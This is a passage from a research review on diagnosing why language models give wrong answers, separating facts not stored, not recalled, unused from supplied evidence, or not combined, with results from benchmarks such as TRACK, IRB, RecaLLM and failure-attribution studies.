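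| | Wrong answers | Repaired by the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, recoverable by reasoning | 2,745 | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not recoverable by reasoning | 1,883 | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, recoverable by reasoning | 1,442 | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not recoverable by reasoning | 1,616 | 33.8% |

In both models, the cue worked about twice as often on errors that reasoning could also repair. One would expect this if both methods help a model recall stored facts.

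Guessing would also be expected to produce this result. One success in 16 attempts is a much looser standard than the majority rule of Calderon and colleagues. A model that picks at random from 20 plausible names has a 56% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 16 tries. Giving the model the answer's first token would help with the same questions, because it rules out most of the 20 names. A model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could say "Paris" without having learned anything about those Games.

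Controls show that it matters which first token is supplied. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it in the two Llama models. A neutral opening that only announced an answer made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B. But a model that was guessing would also do better with a correct first token than with a wrong one, so these results can't show whether the models recalled the answers or guessed them.

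Sok and colleagues therefore designed a control for guessing. They chose questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely openings, and paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city. They ran each question once with its own correct token and once with its partner's. For the main comparison, they kept questions where the model had given the two tokens about equal probability beforehand. If the model only uses the token to narrow its guesses, it should continue from "P" and from "L" with equal confidence, but if it has stored the answer, it should be more confident after the correct token.

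The correct start did so in 66.7% of 2,332 questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 65.0% of 1,485 for the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B were 64.2% and 60.0%. With this many questions, luck is very unlikely to explain the results, so the models must hold some information about the answers that they fail to use.

The effect is modest. If a model either recognised the right start or was equally likely to prefer the right and wrong ones, 66.7% would mean it recognised about a third of the right starts, and 60.0% a fifth. The wrong token also changed the model's answer at least as often as the right one did (78% against 74% for Llama 3.1 8B). Many of the cue's repairs on these questions could therefore still be guesses. However, the control covers the questions where recall looked least likely, and in about two-fifths of the Llama models' errors,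 the right start had been among the model's likely candidates.

Because of this uncertainty, the share of wrong answers counted as recall failures depends on whether one sign of a stored fact is enough or both are required. For Llama 3.1 8B, 70% of the wrong answers recovered under reasoning or the cue, and 36% recovered under both. For the 70B model, the figures are 65% and 29%.

### Three causes and three conditions

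A test needs a third condition, between no help and the full fact, to separate facts the model never stored from facts it failed to recall. This condition helps the model recall the fact without stating it. The expected results for a question that depends on one uncertain fact are as follows.

| Cause of the wrong answer | No help | A cue or time to reason | The full fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalled | Wrong | Right | Right |
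| Not stored | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Not combined | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The middle condition has to help the model recall facts more than time to reason does. Among the facts that GPT-5 did not know even with reasoning, about three-quarters passed the storage test, as did 87% for Gemini 3 Pro. If the middle condition only gave the model time to reason, the experimenter would label nearly all of those facts "not stored". If the experimenter knows a text that the model probably saw in training, a better cue is the opening of that text, cut off before the answer. This cue also makes guessing easier, so the experimenter should try it on facts that the model can't have learned as well.

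Multi-hop questions need extra care, because time to reason helps a model combine facts as well as recall them, as it did for GPT-4o with the chemistry passages. If a model answers the question about Humphrey's aunt only after reasoning, it may have recalled his mother's name or worked out the relationship. A first-token cue would be even worse, because "Mary" would steer the model away from "Eleanor" without any reasoning about the family.

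The experimenter should therefore apply the first two conditions to each fact separately, by asking who Humphrey's mother was and who her sisters were. If the model answers both without help but fails the full question, it has failed to combine the facts, or at least to see that it needed them. If it misses one, the cue shows whether it has stored that fact. The full question with both facts in the prompt then tests whether the model can combine them. The model should have time to reason on this question, since it can fail simply because it had to answer at once. These tests also identify questions that the model fails for two reasons, such as a fact it never stored and an inference it can't make, which the table would put under "not combined".

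## Evidence that is supplied but not used

A model that still answers wrongly with the full fact in its prompt may have failed before combining any facts. It may have kept an older belief, answered from a search result without opening the page, or miscopied the fact after a long stretch of reasoning. The usual interpretation would count all of these as failed reasoning, even if the model could easily have drawn the inference from facts it accepted. Such failures may account for part of Gemini 3 Pro's ten-point drop with the full document set in DeR².

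### Checking that the evidence was there

An experimenter can say that a model ignored the evidence only if the evidence was enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues used a language model to label whether texts were sufficient. It is given only the question and the text, not the reference answer or the tested model's response. It may combine facts in the text, but it may not add links that the text lacks. For example, a text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also says that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

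The method needs no reference answer, so it also works on live questions. But a text can count as sufficient even if it supports a false answer. A model that follows such a text is marked wrong even though it used its evidence.

The 93% agreement with human labels required a worked example in the prompt. Without one, agreement fell to 87%, and checking whether the reference answer appears in the text reached 81%. Even with the example, labeling errors can inflate the number of apparent failures to use the text. Suppose 200 texts are labeled sufficient and 13 of those labels are wrong, about the rate on the test set. A model that correctly answers 90% of the other 187 questions makes about 19 errors on them. If the model also fails ten of the 13 mislabeled questions, about a third of its 29 apparent failures come from bad labels.

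Adding text also makes models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. If an experimenter counts declined questions as failures, some of the correct answers after text is added may come from the model guessing more often.

*IRB* checks both whether a model can answer from memory and whether retrieval found the right documents. Its 1,000 questions come from sentences in recent Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite. Retrieval counts as correct only if the five supplied documents include all the gold documents. The table gives the percentage of right answers in each of the four resulting groups for five of the eight models, excluding questions with a false premise.

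| | Memory right, retrieval right | Memory right, retrieval wrong | Memory wrong, retrieval right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 87.9 | 84.4 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4 | 68.9 | 87.7 | 52.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 45.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.5 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 40.2 |

The third column is a recovery rate, which is between 82% and 88% for all eight models. The last column is the recovery rate for documents that supposedly didn't contain the evidence, and it is still 40% to 54%. One explanation suggested in the paper is that other documents also contained the answer, or enough context to deduce or recall it. We therefore can't attribute all of the 84% that GPT-5 recovered to the gold documents. Subtracting each of the first two columns from 100 gives the harm rate. GPT-4.1 lost 2.6% of its right answers when retrieval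 was correct and 31.1% when it wasn't.

The paper concludes that frontier models are "already highly reliable readers". That seems fair for these questions, most of which depend on a single fact (only 6% are multi-hop). But that also makes it unlikely that failures of inference explain most of the 12–18% that models still got wrong with the right documents. Some of the questions were faulty (reviewers found 5% of a sample malformed), and in other cases the model may have had the fact and not used it.

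### Facts that contradict what a model learned

One reason a model may not use a supplied fact is that it conflicts with what the model has already learned. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 questions that need an average of four or five facts each. A third are multi-hop questions from Wikidata, such as where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. Another third are programming problems, where the facts are correct ways to call library functions. The rest are mathematics problems, where the facts are steps in the solution.

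Feng and colleagues first ask the model about each fact ten times and count the fact as unknown unless the correct answer is the most common response. They then ask the full question with and without the unknown facts in the prompt. For example, a model that still believes Rishi Sunak is the prime minister would be told that Keir Starmer is. Supplying only the facts the model lacks tests recovery more cleanly than supplying whole passages. However, the prompt for the initial questions tells the model to guess if necessary, so some of the supplied facts may conflict with a guess instead of a settled belief.

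The table shows the percentage of right answers without and with the facts.

| | Wikidata | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6 → 34.0 | 29.3 → 27.1 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 → 90.9 | 24.3 → 26.3 | 58.6 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8 → 91.6 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 85.0 → 87.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8 → 93.7 | 48.0 → 49.2 | 94.0 → 98.7 |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that supplying correct facts can make a model less accurate than supplying none. When they added the facts after the question, as in the table, the largest drop for any of the seven models was 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The clear drops came with MeLLo, a method that splits the question into smaller ones and searches the supplied facts for each. With MeLLo, Llama 3.2 11B fell from 32.6% to 22.0% on Wikidata, from 29.3% to 17.1% on code and from 40.4% to 23.4% on mathematics. But MeLLo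 also changes how the model works through the question, so the facts may not have caused these drops.

On Wikidata, the Qwen and GPT models recovered at least 87% of their failures, so memories that contradicted the supplied facts did little to prevent recovery. Leakage helped, because the last fact in each chain names the answer, and a model that lacked that fact was given it in the prompt.

The Llama results are harder to believe. The facts raised the three Llama models' scores by at most 1.5 points. When Feng and colleagues supplied the missing facts for all 500 questions at once, a stricter score for Qwen3 1.7B fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while the Llama models' scores hardly moved. This could happen if the Llama models made no use of the facts, or if an error in the setup meant they never received them.

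Supplying the facts helped no model much on code. GPT-4.1 mini had a knowledge gap on only 119 of the 500 problems, which limits the possible overall gain, but even on those 119 its accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.7%. On the Wikidata questions where it had a gap, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 95.3%.

Feng and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check whether the model's written reasoning implied every fact the question required, to separate unfaithful use of the facts from flawed reasoning. They report how many responses had a right answer, how many passed this check, and how many did both. From these figures we can calculate how often right and wrong answers passed or failed the check. The results are shown here in percent for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with the facts supplied.

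| | Wikidata | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with every fact in the reasoning | 79.6 | 40.6 | 87.2 |
| Right, with some fact missing | 14.2 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Wrong, with every fact in the reasoning | 0.3 | 36.4 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with some fact missing | 5.9 | 15.5 | 1.2 |

By this measure, flawed reasoning accounts for 70% of o4-mini's errors on code and only 5% on Wikidata. The Wikidata figure is low almost by construction, because the last fact names the answer, so a model whose reasoning contains every fact has already stated the answer. The code figure is more informative, because a program can call every function correctly and still do the wrong thing with the data.

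The bottom row also mixes disregard of evidence with other causes. The prompt may have left out the missing fact because the model already knew it. One early mistake can also make every later fact in the chain go missing, and Feng and colleagues found that such knock-on failures made up as much as 32% of all fact outcomes. Finally, the model may have used a fact without writing down that step.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models with documents that contradicted their knowledge and found that how the conflict was presented mattered more than which model was used. This fits the earlier result for Nemotron, which recovered far less often when the conversation included its own wrong answer.

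Memory can help as well as interfere. *MemoReason* (2026) compared nine models on factual documents and on fictitious versions that the models couldn't have memorized. On questions whose answer was a piece of the text and differed between versions, all nine did worse with the fictitious documents, six of them significantly. Some right answers about factual documents therefore seem to depend on what the model remembers, so even a recovery doesn't prove that the model relied on the text alone.

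### Pages left unopened or unheeded

A model that runs its own searches can also miss evidence by not opening the pages it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among their models. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. With its own web search, Luna opened no pages in 53.6% of its runs.

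The clearest experiment used 50 claims that an athlete played for a club he had in fact left in 2026. Three open-weight models judged each claim with no evidence, with a list of search results that included the athlete's current Wikipedia page, and with that page already in the prompt. The table counts how often they endorsed the outdated claim. (Empty replies account for the totals below 50.)

| | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
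|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Page among the search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

In all 14 of its failures with the search results, gemma-4-31b opened no page. It clearly understood the page once it was in the prompt, so a recovery test would attribute these 14 errors to missing knowledge. The fact was indeed missing from what the model had read, but the model could have found it by opening one page.

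The search results also contained conflicting evidence. Among the 47 sports facts in the main analysis, the short extracts in the results gave the current club for 34 and the old club for 33. A model that read only the extracts may have chosen wrongly between the two clubs.

Qwen3-8b endorsed one outdated claim with no evidence and eight with the page in the prompt. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that good evidence did harm, because all 50 claims were false and the models could reply that they were unable to verify a claim. A model with no relevant knowledge could therefore have avoided every error by never endorsing a claim. The eight endorsements are more informative, because the new club was named on the page.

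Walters and colleagues also tested whether a reminder would help. In one task, the model has to find the one outdated statement in a short list about a person. The instructions normally come before the pages the model opens, so it may have read a great deal by the time it answers. The researchers reran 157 failed checks, repeating the full prompt after each opened page. This fixed 41 (26.1%), including 16 of 61 for qwen3-8b, 11 of 34 for gpt-oss-20b and one of 22 for gemma-4-31b. The result for gemma-4-31b may be low because it seldom opens pages, and it gets a reminder only after opening one.

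These repairs involved no new evidence. A typical recovery test puts the evidence and the question together in a new prompt, so part of its effect could come from restating the question. The study has no rerun without the reminder, so chance may also have contributed to the 41, although most of the models ran at temperature zero.

In a further experiment, Walters and colleagues examined three models while they chose between an athlete's old and new clubs. The prompt first stated the old club as a known fact and then, in one version, gave the athlete's current Wikipedia page. At each layer, or stage of processing, the researchers converted the model's internal state into a provisional ranking of possible next words. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, qwen3-8b switched from Newcastle United to the correct answer, Barcelona, when given the page, while gpt-oss-20b kept Newcastle. Overall, gpt-oss-20b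 kept the old club in 34 of 57 cases, qwen3-8b in 13 of 53 and gemma-4-31b in 9 of 71.

Even in these failures, the page raised the new club's score. In qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club typically ranked above the old one for several layers before the old one overtook it near the end. So the models had processed the page, but its effect was too small to change the answer. This doesn't show that the models favored memory over the page, because the prompt also included a claim naming the old club. Establishing a cause would also require altering the internal scores to see whether the answer changes, which the study did not do.

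### Facts lost during reasoning

A model can also fail to reproduce a supplied fact that it has accepted and located. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, tested this with a long list of numbered entries, each containing a random ten-character string. In the direct version, the prompt gives an entry's number and the model must return the string. In the other version, the prompt gives a mathematics problem whose solution is the number, so the model has to reason before it looks up the string.

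In a third version, Whitecross and Rahimi took runs in which the model had solved the problem and cut them off where it began to look up the entry. They then inserted the correct number and the start of the entry exactly as it appeared in the list, so the model only had to copy the string. The table gives the percentage of strings that were correct. Prompts were 4,000 to 32,000 tokens long, except in the last row.

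| | Asked directly | After reasoning | After reasoning, with the number inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64,000–128,000 tokens | 25.5 | 2.2 | 7.9 |

In one run, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that it needed entry 2880, went through more than 250 entry numbers from memory, and gave a string that wasn't in that entry. It gave the same wrong string when the number and the start of the entry were inserted. A recovery test would count this as failed reasoning, even though there was nothing left to infer.

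Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the text the model writes while reasoning acts as a distractor. If so, a fresh prompt should help. The direct version is close to a fresh prompt, since it has the same kind of list but no preceding mathematics. Li, Shi and Li's HotpotQA results suggest the same, because their model recovered far more often when it discarded its old reasoning.

The effect may not be as large on ordinary questions, where the answer is usually a name. A name is easier to reproduce than ten random characters, and a small slip in it often doesn't matter. Whitecross and Rahimi's remedy gives some evidence of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to mark where it needs a quotation. While it quotes, it is restricted to text that occurs word for word earlier in the prompt or in its own output. This restriction raised the trained model's score from 72.1% to 92.8% on the task with the mathematics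 problem, but lowered it from 70.2% to 62.2% on multi-hop questions. Inexact copying was therefore a serious obstacle in the artificial task, but probably not the main one in multi-hop questions.

### Whether using evidence is part of reasoning

Researchers disagree about what to call these failures, and the choice affects whether a model is judged to have failed at reasoning. Whitecross and Rahimi describe finding evidence in a prompt and reasoning as "deeply intertwined", because a model often has to reason to identify what to look for. Failures to resolve conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory can also be seen as reasoning failures. For example, a model given today's date and a recent page about a footballer should infer that its memory is out of date, so failing to do so is a failure of inference.

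On this broad view, any answer that stays wrong with sufficient evidence and sound scoring is a reasoning failure. For o4-mini on TRACK, that would be 6.2% of the Wikidata questions and 51.9% of the code problems. But an answer that becomes correct once the facts are supplied can then hide a reasoning failure too. For example, gemma-4-31b showed poor judgement when it relied on a search extract without checking the page, and supplying the page meant it no longer had to decide whether to check.

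On the narrow view, reasoning starts from the facts a model has accepted. Feng and colleagues separate accepting facts from reasoning in this way, and by their measure o4-mini's reasoning failures fall to 0.3% on Wikidata and 36.4% on code. On this view, the recovery rate gives only an upper limit on failed reasoning, and finding the actual amount requires a second measurement.

*HealthContradict* (2025), a study of conflicting medical information, takes the questions that a model gets wrong without any text and calculates the share it still gets wrong when given a correct text. This share equals 1 − R, which is usually attributed to failed reasoning, but the study calls it "over-reliance on parametric knowledge". The number alone doesn't establish either cause. A model that believed the text but misread its implications would also count as over-reliant.

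The narrow view is more useful for deciding what to fix. Repeating the question or starting a fresh prompt can help a model that loses track of a fact, but it won't help one that can't draw the inference. The broad view is good enough for predicting how often a system will be wrong, since its users get a wrong answer either way.

To apply the narrow view, an experimenter has to measure whether the model used the text. Accuracy alone can't show this because, as *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out, a model may ignore the text and still happen to answer correctly. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) therefore measures accuracy on a document separately from how the model responds when the crucial evidence in it changes. For the question about Humphrey, an experimenter could replace Mary de Bohun with an invented sister, Joan. A model that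 then answers "Joan" is using the paragraph and can make the inference. A model that still answers "Mary" is probably relying on memory. If the model answers "Eleanor" both before and after the change, the change reveals little, and the experimenter has to check whether the model can at least name Eleanor's sister from the text.

Following every change isn't ideal either. Feng and colleagues warn that models that do well on TRACK could be easier to mislead with false information. A model that rejects what it is told about Joan may be using its knowledge of the de Bohun family sensibly, even though the test would count it as ignoring the evidence.

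## What people and models find when they read the remaining errors

An experimenter can test whether the paragraph affects the answer by replacing Mary with Joan in it. If the model answers "Eleanor" both times, the usual next step is to read what it wrote and assign a cause. Reading can reveal problems the experiment wasn't designed to detect, such as a faulty question or an answer that breaks off early. But the reader sees only one attempt and has to guess what would have happened if something in it had been different.

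### A hundred failures with all the evidence supplied

Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, invented a software company with 530 employees, generated 39,190 messages, documents and other records for it, and wrote 815 answerable questions. Because the company is fictional, no model could have learned about it in training. Without the records, GPT-4o scored zero on three of the four question types, so its scores on those types with the gold evidence (53 to 69 out of 100) are also its recovery rates.

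With only the gold evidence in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 85.8 and DeepSeek-R1 76.9. Gemini scored zero on 71 questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 108. Choubey and colleagues read 50 of each model's zero-scoring answers and sorted them into three groups. The last two columns of the table scale the results from these samples up to all 71 and 108 answers.

| | DeepSeek-R1, of 50 | Gemini, of 50 | DeepSeek-R1, scaled to 108 | Gemini, scaled to 71 |
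|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 15 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| Flawed reasoning | 24 | 32 | 52 | 45 |
| Incomplete use of the evidence | 11 | 16 | 24 | 23 |

Flawed reasoning makes up a larger share of Gemini's failures, but only because Gemini nearly always gave an answer. The two models' estimated numbers of reasoning failures are close, and samples of 50 are too small to show which model had more. Most of the difference between them comes from questions that DeepSeek-R1 left unanswered, either because it used up its output allowance on reasoning or because it replied that the evidence wasn't enough. On the usual reading of the recovery test, these would also count as failed reasoning, though a larger allowance might fix some of them.

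The flawed reasoning mostly concerned earlier releases of a product. When asked who had worked on the previous release, both models tended to name current team members who were only discussing its documents. The expected answer was the people who had written those documents or reported bugs at the time. The models could have made a poor inference, but they may also have lacked the rule that the benchmark's makers used to decide who counts as having worked on a release. An experimenter could test this by adding the rule to the prompt. If the models then answered correctly, they had lacked a fact that the gold evidence left out.

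The third group is just as hard to classify. To find the customer with the most active bugs, a model has to collect every report, remove the resolved ones and put back any that customers reopened. Both models counted only the reopened bugs. They may have missed the other reports or misinterpreted "active".

Answers that scored zero also account for only a little over half of the credit each model lost. The rest was lost on partly right answers, which Choubey and colleagues did not sort by cause. They found that their automatic grader agreed with people about which answers were wrong, but they give no agreement figure for the causes of the errors.

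### How far readers agree on a cause

Reviewers can agree much less about why an answer is wrong than about whether it is correct. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), twelve models solved mathematics problems in eleven languages. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for cases where a model noticed a necessary detail and later dropped or misused it. Native speakers checked 179 of the answers.

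Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The judge and the native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (0.932), but barely more than chance on whether it showed this failure (0.093). Two native speakers agreed with each other much more closely about the failure (0.659). When the judge received the human readers' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Readers therefore apply the label fairly consistently, but only when they work from the same instructions.

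The judge also found evidence for more than one cause in 775 of the 1,546 failures, and the model-made labels in DeR² overlapped in the same way. Beesetty's program assigned each failure to the first category that fitted, so reordering the categories changed one category's share from 26.4% to 76.4%.

In one pair of problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out a clause that the reference answer depended on. The models solved the translated versions, but the judge recorded failed reasoning. Beesetty found the fault, which no change in the score would have revealed, by tracing the judge's disagreements with the native speakers back to individual problems.

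### Why agreement doesn't establish a cause

Even readers who agree may be naming something that accompanies failures without causing them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell the two apart from a finished transcript. Their example is from ActBench, another group's collection of tests for unsafe behaviour by agents. The harmful instruction arrived in a reply from an outside service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of all the test tasks used that route, so the first figure is not evidence that the route is particularly dangerous.

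An alternative to reading the errors is to change the suspected cause and run the model again. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible for a failure if replacing it and redoing everything after it changes the outcome. Supplying a missing fact works the same way. *CausalFlow* tries several replacements and needs only one to succeed, so when a task's outcome varies between runs, a step that didn't cause the failure could be blamed by chance. Rerunning the task without a replacement would show how often the outcome changes on its own.

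The model's notes may have caused the failed attempts at the question about Humphrey's aunt, since in them the model kept planning to check relationships it had already read about. Removing the notes and asking again with the same paragraphs would test this. In Diehl and Lim's separate run, the model answered correctly in a fresh call without notes, but that call also omitted its earlier wrong answer, so the notes may not have been the cause.

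Models that read transcripts are often wrong about where a failure began. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best model picked the faulty step about 14% of the time. The task is hard partly because an agent usually decides on a harmful action in one step and carries it out in another. People do better but also find it hard. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts working independently scored 0.64 for agreement on the faulty step, on a scale similar to kappa.

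A high score would not prove that a judge had found the cause, either. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that simple predictors matched or beat GPT-4.1 on three benchmarks of this kind. In one dataset, steps with no written reasoning always followed the deliberately inserted error. Judges trained on that dataset did very well, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

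### Errors that only one system records

Fixed rules can assign causes consistently, but the causes they find depend on what a system records. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two systems on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Both use GPT-4o-mini and the same search tools. A-RAG decides freely what to search for. ExecutionRAG also keeps a list of open sub-questions, marks each as resolved when the model judges that it has enough evidence, and answers when none remain open or its search budget runs out.

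One question asks who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. A-RAG selected William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and searched for his wife. ExecutionRAG kept the publisher, Frederick Douglass, as a candidate and found Helen Pitts Douglass.

Wei and colleagues gave each wrong answer the first cause that applied, in the order shown here.

| | A-RAG | ExecutionRAG |
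|---|---|---|
| The two scoring methods disagreed | 81 | 91 |
| The model gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

For both systems, a wrong answer counts as a reasoning error if the search found every gold passage. For ExecutionRAG, the category also includes cases where the model marked a sub-question as resolved while a gold passage was still missing. A-RAG can also answer too early, but it keeps no list of sub-questions, so the rules classify its mistake as missing evidence. Wei and colleagues warn that part of the rise in reasoning errors reflects this difference in what is visible and doesn't show that the model reasons worse with a list.

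The same caution applies to the fall in missing evidence, the largest reported change. The paper doesn't report how many of the 138 reasoning errors were premature. Under the rule used for A-RAG, the premature ones would count as missing evidence, so ExecutionRAG's total is between 234 and 372, and the fall is between 10 and 148 answers. With a different model for matching queries to passages, A-RAG had 383 such failures and ExecutionRAG had between 274 and 395, so the number may not have fallen. The list helped overall, since accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2% in the first comparison, but we can't tell from the labels how much of that gain came from finding more evidence.

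"Missing evidence" also describes only what the search failed to find. Some of A-RAG's 382 answers would have been wrong even with every passage. When Diehl and Lim added the unread paragraphs, most of their failed MuSiQue answers still weren't exact matches. A-RAG might do better, but the only way to know is to supply the passages.

### Checking labels by supplying the facts

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* relies on inspection alone. It sorts into four groups the 124 HotpotQA questions that none of its eight models answered correctly, and concludes that the main obstacle was missing knowledge, not weak reasoning. The largest group, 64 "knowledge gaps", contains questions about obscure facts supposedly absent from the models' training. But a wrong answer looks the same whether a model never stored the fact or failed to recall it.

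The second group is ambiguously defined. The study calls it "numerical reasoning" but describes it as trouble recalling exact dates and quantities. If these 32 questions belong with the knowledge gaps, missing or unrecalled facts explain 77% of the failures instead of 52%.

The models could answer some of the 124 questions without added facts. Using settings with little randomness, the eight models had together solved 57 of the original 181 hard questions. Three of them then made five more attempts each with more randomness, and at least one attempt was right on 84 of the 181. Even if those 84 include all of the first 57, the models correctly answered at least 27 of the "unsolvable" questions. A few of these answers may be lucky guesses, given 15 attempts per question, and all 27 questions could lie outside the 64 knowledge gaps.

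The study leaves supplying the missing context to future work. If its labels are correct, the results should look like this.

| Label | Questions | Expected result with the facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 64 | Right, though a cue or a rerun without the facts does not help |
| Numerical | 32 | Right if the model lacked the number, still wrong if it miscalculated |
| Format mismatch | 18 | Right according to a human reader, with or without the facts |
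| Entity confusion | 10 | Right if the model lacked a distinguishing fact, still wrong if it mixes up the names in the text |

*ChemExplain* ran this kind of check on its chemistry questions, and the results supported most of its knowledge-gap labels. Even a good match between labels and results wouldn't show that every label is correct, because supplying knowledge can also fix errors labelled as misapplying a known rule, as happened with Kim and colleagues' Korean exam questions.

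### Right answers inside a model that answers wrongly

Researchers can also look for the right answer in a model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, used logic questions that supply all the necessary facts. One prompt includes the statements that Ivo is a marn, every marn is a pavo, every pavo is a joto and every joto is bright. The model has to decide whether "Ivo is bright" is true, false or unknown.

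Yan and colleagues calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the three possible answers and take the most probable as its prediction, instead of having the model write an answer. On 1,000 questions, Qwen3.5-9B predicted "unknown" 999 times and was right a third of the time, no better than guessing. Since every fact was in the prompt, the usual interpretation would be that the model can't reason.

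They then trained a simple classifier on 2,000 questions with known answers to predict the right answer from the model's internal state just before it replies. The classifier was right 83% of the time on the same 1,000 questions, whose rules were worded differently from those in the training set. Classifiers trained on random labels stayed near chance.

A second method uses only the model's own scores, so it needs no correct answers. It adds one fixed number to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false", chosen so that the three answers come out about equally often on a separate set of questions. As few as 25 questions are enough. For one question whose answer is "true", the scores changed as follows.

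| | "True" | "False" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −5.89 | −6.18 | −3.49 |
| Number added | 3.25 | 1.55 | 0 |
| After the correction | −2.64 | −4.63 | −3.49 |

The correction raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2% on these questions and from 33.4% to 67.8% on ProofWriter, a similar test in more natural language. Yan and colleagues report gains of 9 to 34 points for the Qwen models, but Qwen3.5-2B gained only about 5 on the logic questions. Two models from the older Pythia family showed no reliable gains.

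On the 1,000 logic questions, the correction fixed 371 of 667 wrong answers (a recovery rate of 56%) and made 102 of 333 right answers wrong (a harm rate of 31%), without supplying any facts. If the scores had carried no information about individual questions, spreading the answers evenly would have fixed only about a third of the wrong answers and made about two-thirds of the right ones wrong. So the model had extracted something relevant from the facts, but a strong preference for "unknown" was hiding it.

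This doesn't establish that the model had worked out the answers, because a classifier trained on 2,000 examples may do part of the inference itself, using partial results or surface patterns in the model's state. A classifier that saw only the words of the prompt reached 64% on questions with familiar wording, but only 38% on reworded ones. Yan and colleagues describe "intact internal logic", but if the model either knew an answer or guessed among three, 60.2% accuracy would mean it knew roughly 40% of the answers.

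The classifier's success also doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it answers. Testing that would require altering the model's internal state. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational and doesn't identify the mechanism behind the errors.

The finding matters most for tests that compare the scores of fixed answers. A model that can write out its reasoning may not show the same bias. Yan and colleagues expect the problem to shrink with free-form answers, but they didn't test this. For multiple-choice tests, a simple first check is to count how often a model picks each option. If it nearly always picks the same one, its wrong answers are poor evidence that it can't reason from the facts.
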